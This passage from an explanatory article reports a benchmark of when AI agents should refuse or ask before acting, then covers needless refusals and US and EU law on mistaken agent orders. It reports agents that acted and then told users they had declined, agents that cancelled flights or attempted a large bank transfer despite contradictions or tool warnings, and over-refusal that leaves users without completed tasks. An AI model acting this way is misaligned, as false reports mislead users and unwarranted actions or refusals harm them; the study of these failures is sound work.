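*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents notice such problems in time. It used 263 pairs of tasks for agents that receive text, not speech. In one version of each pair, the agent should do the task. In the other, a single change means it should refuse or ask the user. The change might be a missing detail, a contradiction in the request, a broken tool or a risk that appears only partway through. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

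None of the 17 models did well. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models succeeded in 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and refrained from acting in 59.1% of those they shouldn't have done. Labs have since released stronger models, but Liu and colleagues found little connection between doing tasks well and stopping when appropriate. Some model families got better at one and worse at the other from one generation to the next.

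In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it carried out the action and then told the user it had declined or needed more information. On tasks that change something, GPT-5.1 did this about one time in ten. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

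This failure is rare, but it is the worst that Liu and colleagues recorded, because the user believes nothing has happened. It would be even worse with a voice agent, since the user would have no screen showing that the booking was cancelled.

Two other results suggest that developers shouldn't leave the decision to the model. Models refused about as often when the task would change something (63.0%) as when it only asked for information (62.0%). When a problem came to light during the task, 74% of the failures involved an agent that went ahead after receiving a warning from one of its tools.

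The developer can enforce a safer order in software. For the flight, the application can block the cancellation until the agent has found the new seat, read out both changes, and received a yes.

### What needless refusals cost

An agent that refused every request would avoid every wrong action, but nobody would use it. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model in AgentAbstain that was better at holding back than at acting. It correctly held back in 79.0% of cases, compared with 65.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but completed only 76.5% of the tasks it should have done, compared with Gemini's 90.5%. Not every uncompleted task was a refusal, since an agent can also attempt a task and miss a step.

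Which of the two models is better depends on the stakes. Suppose every missed task counts as a needless refusal and costs the user G + M, or 1.5 in the units of the rent payment. With C = 10, the more cautious model is better only if it should decline more than 13% of requests. With C = 1000, that threshold falls to about one request in 650. An agent that controls both the music and the bank account should therefore be more cautious with the bank account.

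The harm from refusing also varies from user to user. The rent calculation used 0.5, which is about right if the user can open the app and finish the payment there, but far too low for someone who can't use a touchscreen and whose rent is due tonight. If the harm to this user exceeds about 4.3, asking once and acting on the yes is better than refusing, despite the risk. An extra check that the user can manage, such as a call-back or approval from a relative, is better than either, so the bank should help them set one up in advance.

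When an agent declines to act, it should leave the user as little to do as possible. After too many wrong PINs, Google's assistant tells the user to complete the action in the device's app. A payment agent could go further and open the app with the payee and amount filled in for the user to check.

### Who pays for a mistaken order

In the United States, the main rule is in section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer, which argues that existing law already provides a framework for purchases by AI agents. Under section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's automated agent can cancel the order if all of these are true:

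- The agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake.
- They told the seller promptly once they noticed it.
- They took reasonable steps to return the goods, or to destroy them if the seller asked.
- They hadn't used the goods or benefited from them.

A seller can't remove this right in its terms and conditions. Arizona's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, follows the model closely.

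The official commentary gives a confirmation screen as an example of an opportunity to correct a mistake. A spoken read-back of the item, price and address would probably count as well. Such a confirmation prevents many mistakes, but it also shifts the loss from the seller to the user when the user misses one. A vague "Is that right?" gives the user no real chance to notice a mistake, so a court could reasonably decide that it doesn't count.

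The section covers only the person's own mistakes, such as saying "fifty" when they meant "fifteen". If the shop's agent mishears, the commentary calls this a system error and generally leaves it to the ordinary law of mistake. But if the user's own agent mishears and orders from a shop, the Act treats the order as the user's own act.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The user misspoke, and the shop's agent ordered without checking | The shop, if the user reports it promptly and returns the goods unused |
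| The user misspoke, heard the wrong order read back and said yes | The user |
| The shop's agent misheard the user | It depends on the law of mistake |
| The user's own agent misheard the user | The user, unless the law of mistake or a claim against the developer helps |
| Someone else ordered through the user's device without permission | The shop, unless it can show that the order was the user's act |

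A shop can use its security procedure as evidence that an order was the user's act. A spoken code might count against a parent whose child overheard it and used it to order something. According to the commentary, the strength of a procedure affects how much weight it deserves as evidence, so a code that the whole family knows should carry little weight.

European Union law is stricter about what the seller must ask. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a consumer who orders online must explicitly acknowledge that the order obliges them to pay. If the seller uses a button, its label must make this clear. If the seller doesn't comply, the consumer isn't bound by the order. For a voice agent, "Shall I go ahead?" looks risky because it doesn't mention payment, and "That will be fifty euros. Do you want to place the order and pay?" is much safer.

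A spoken yes on its own doesn't meet the EU's standard for authenticating most electronic payments. The second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, requires banks to use at least two independent elements, which can be something the customer knows, something they have, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the authentication must also be tied to the specific amount and payee. Some payments are exempt, including some small ones.

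If a thief makes a payment from a customer's account, the bank normally has to refund it, though the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they were grossly negligent. But if the customer approves a payment on their phone that the agent misheard, the bank can treat it as authorised, and the customer then has to get the money back from whoever received it.
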